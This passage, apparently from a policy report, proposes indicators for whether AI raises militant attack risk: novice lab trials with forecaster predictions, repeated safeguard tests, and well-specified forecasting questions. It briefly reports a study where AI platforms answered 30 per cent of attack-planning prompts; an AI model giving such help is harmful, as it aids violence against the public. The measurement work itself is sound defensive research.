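| Destructive cyberattacks by militants | Still none, or isolated | Repeated attacks by groups without trained hackers |
| Success rate of plots that use AI | Close to that of similar plots without it | Clearly higher, after allowing for skill and choice of weapon |

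The laboratory trial is the most useful of these because forecasters have already predicted its results. They expect about 7 per cent of novices with AI to finish the core tasks if researchers repeat the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. If 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median forecaster would raise their estimate of the annual outbreak risk to 0.7 per cent. Researchers could run the trial now, without waiting for anyone to attempt an attack.

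The last indicator is the hardest to measure because it requires records of plots that failed or that police stopped early, including ones where nobody used AI, and investigators would have to check each one for AI use.

Tests of safeguards can give an earlier warning if researchers repeat them in the same form. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which five platforms gave relevant answers to 30 per cent of prompts about planning attacks. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark of 27 models, launched in July 2026, uses different prompts and grading, so comparing the two results would not reveal a trend. Repeating the 2026 test each year would show whether models are becoming more likely to help, but not whether that help works.

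Forecasting questions need the same discipline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) specified the type of attacker, the type of target and a closing date of 1 July 2026. A similar question about militants should also specify what evidence would show that AI made a difference, and allow a few years after the closing date for that evidence to come out.
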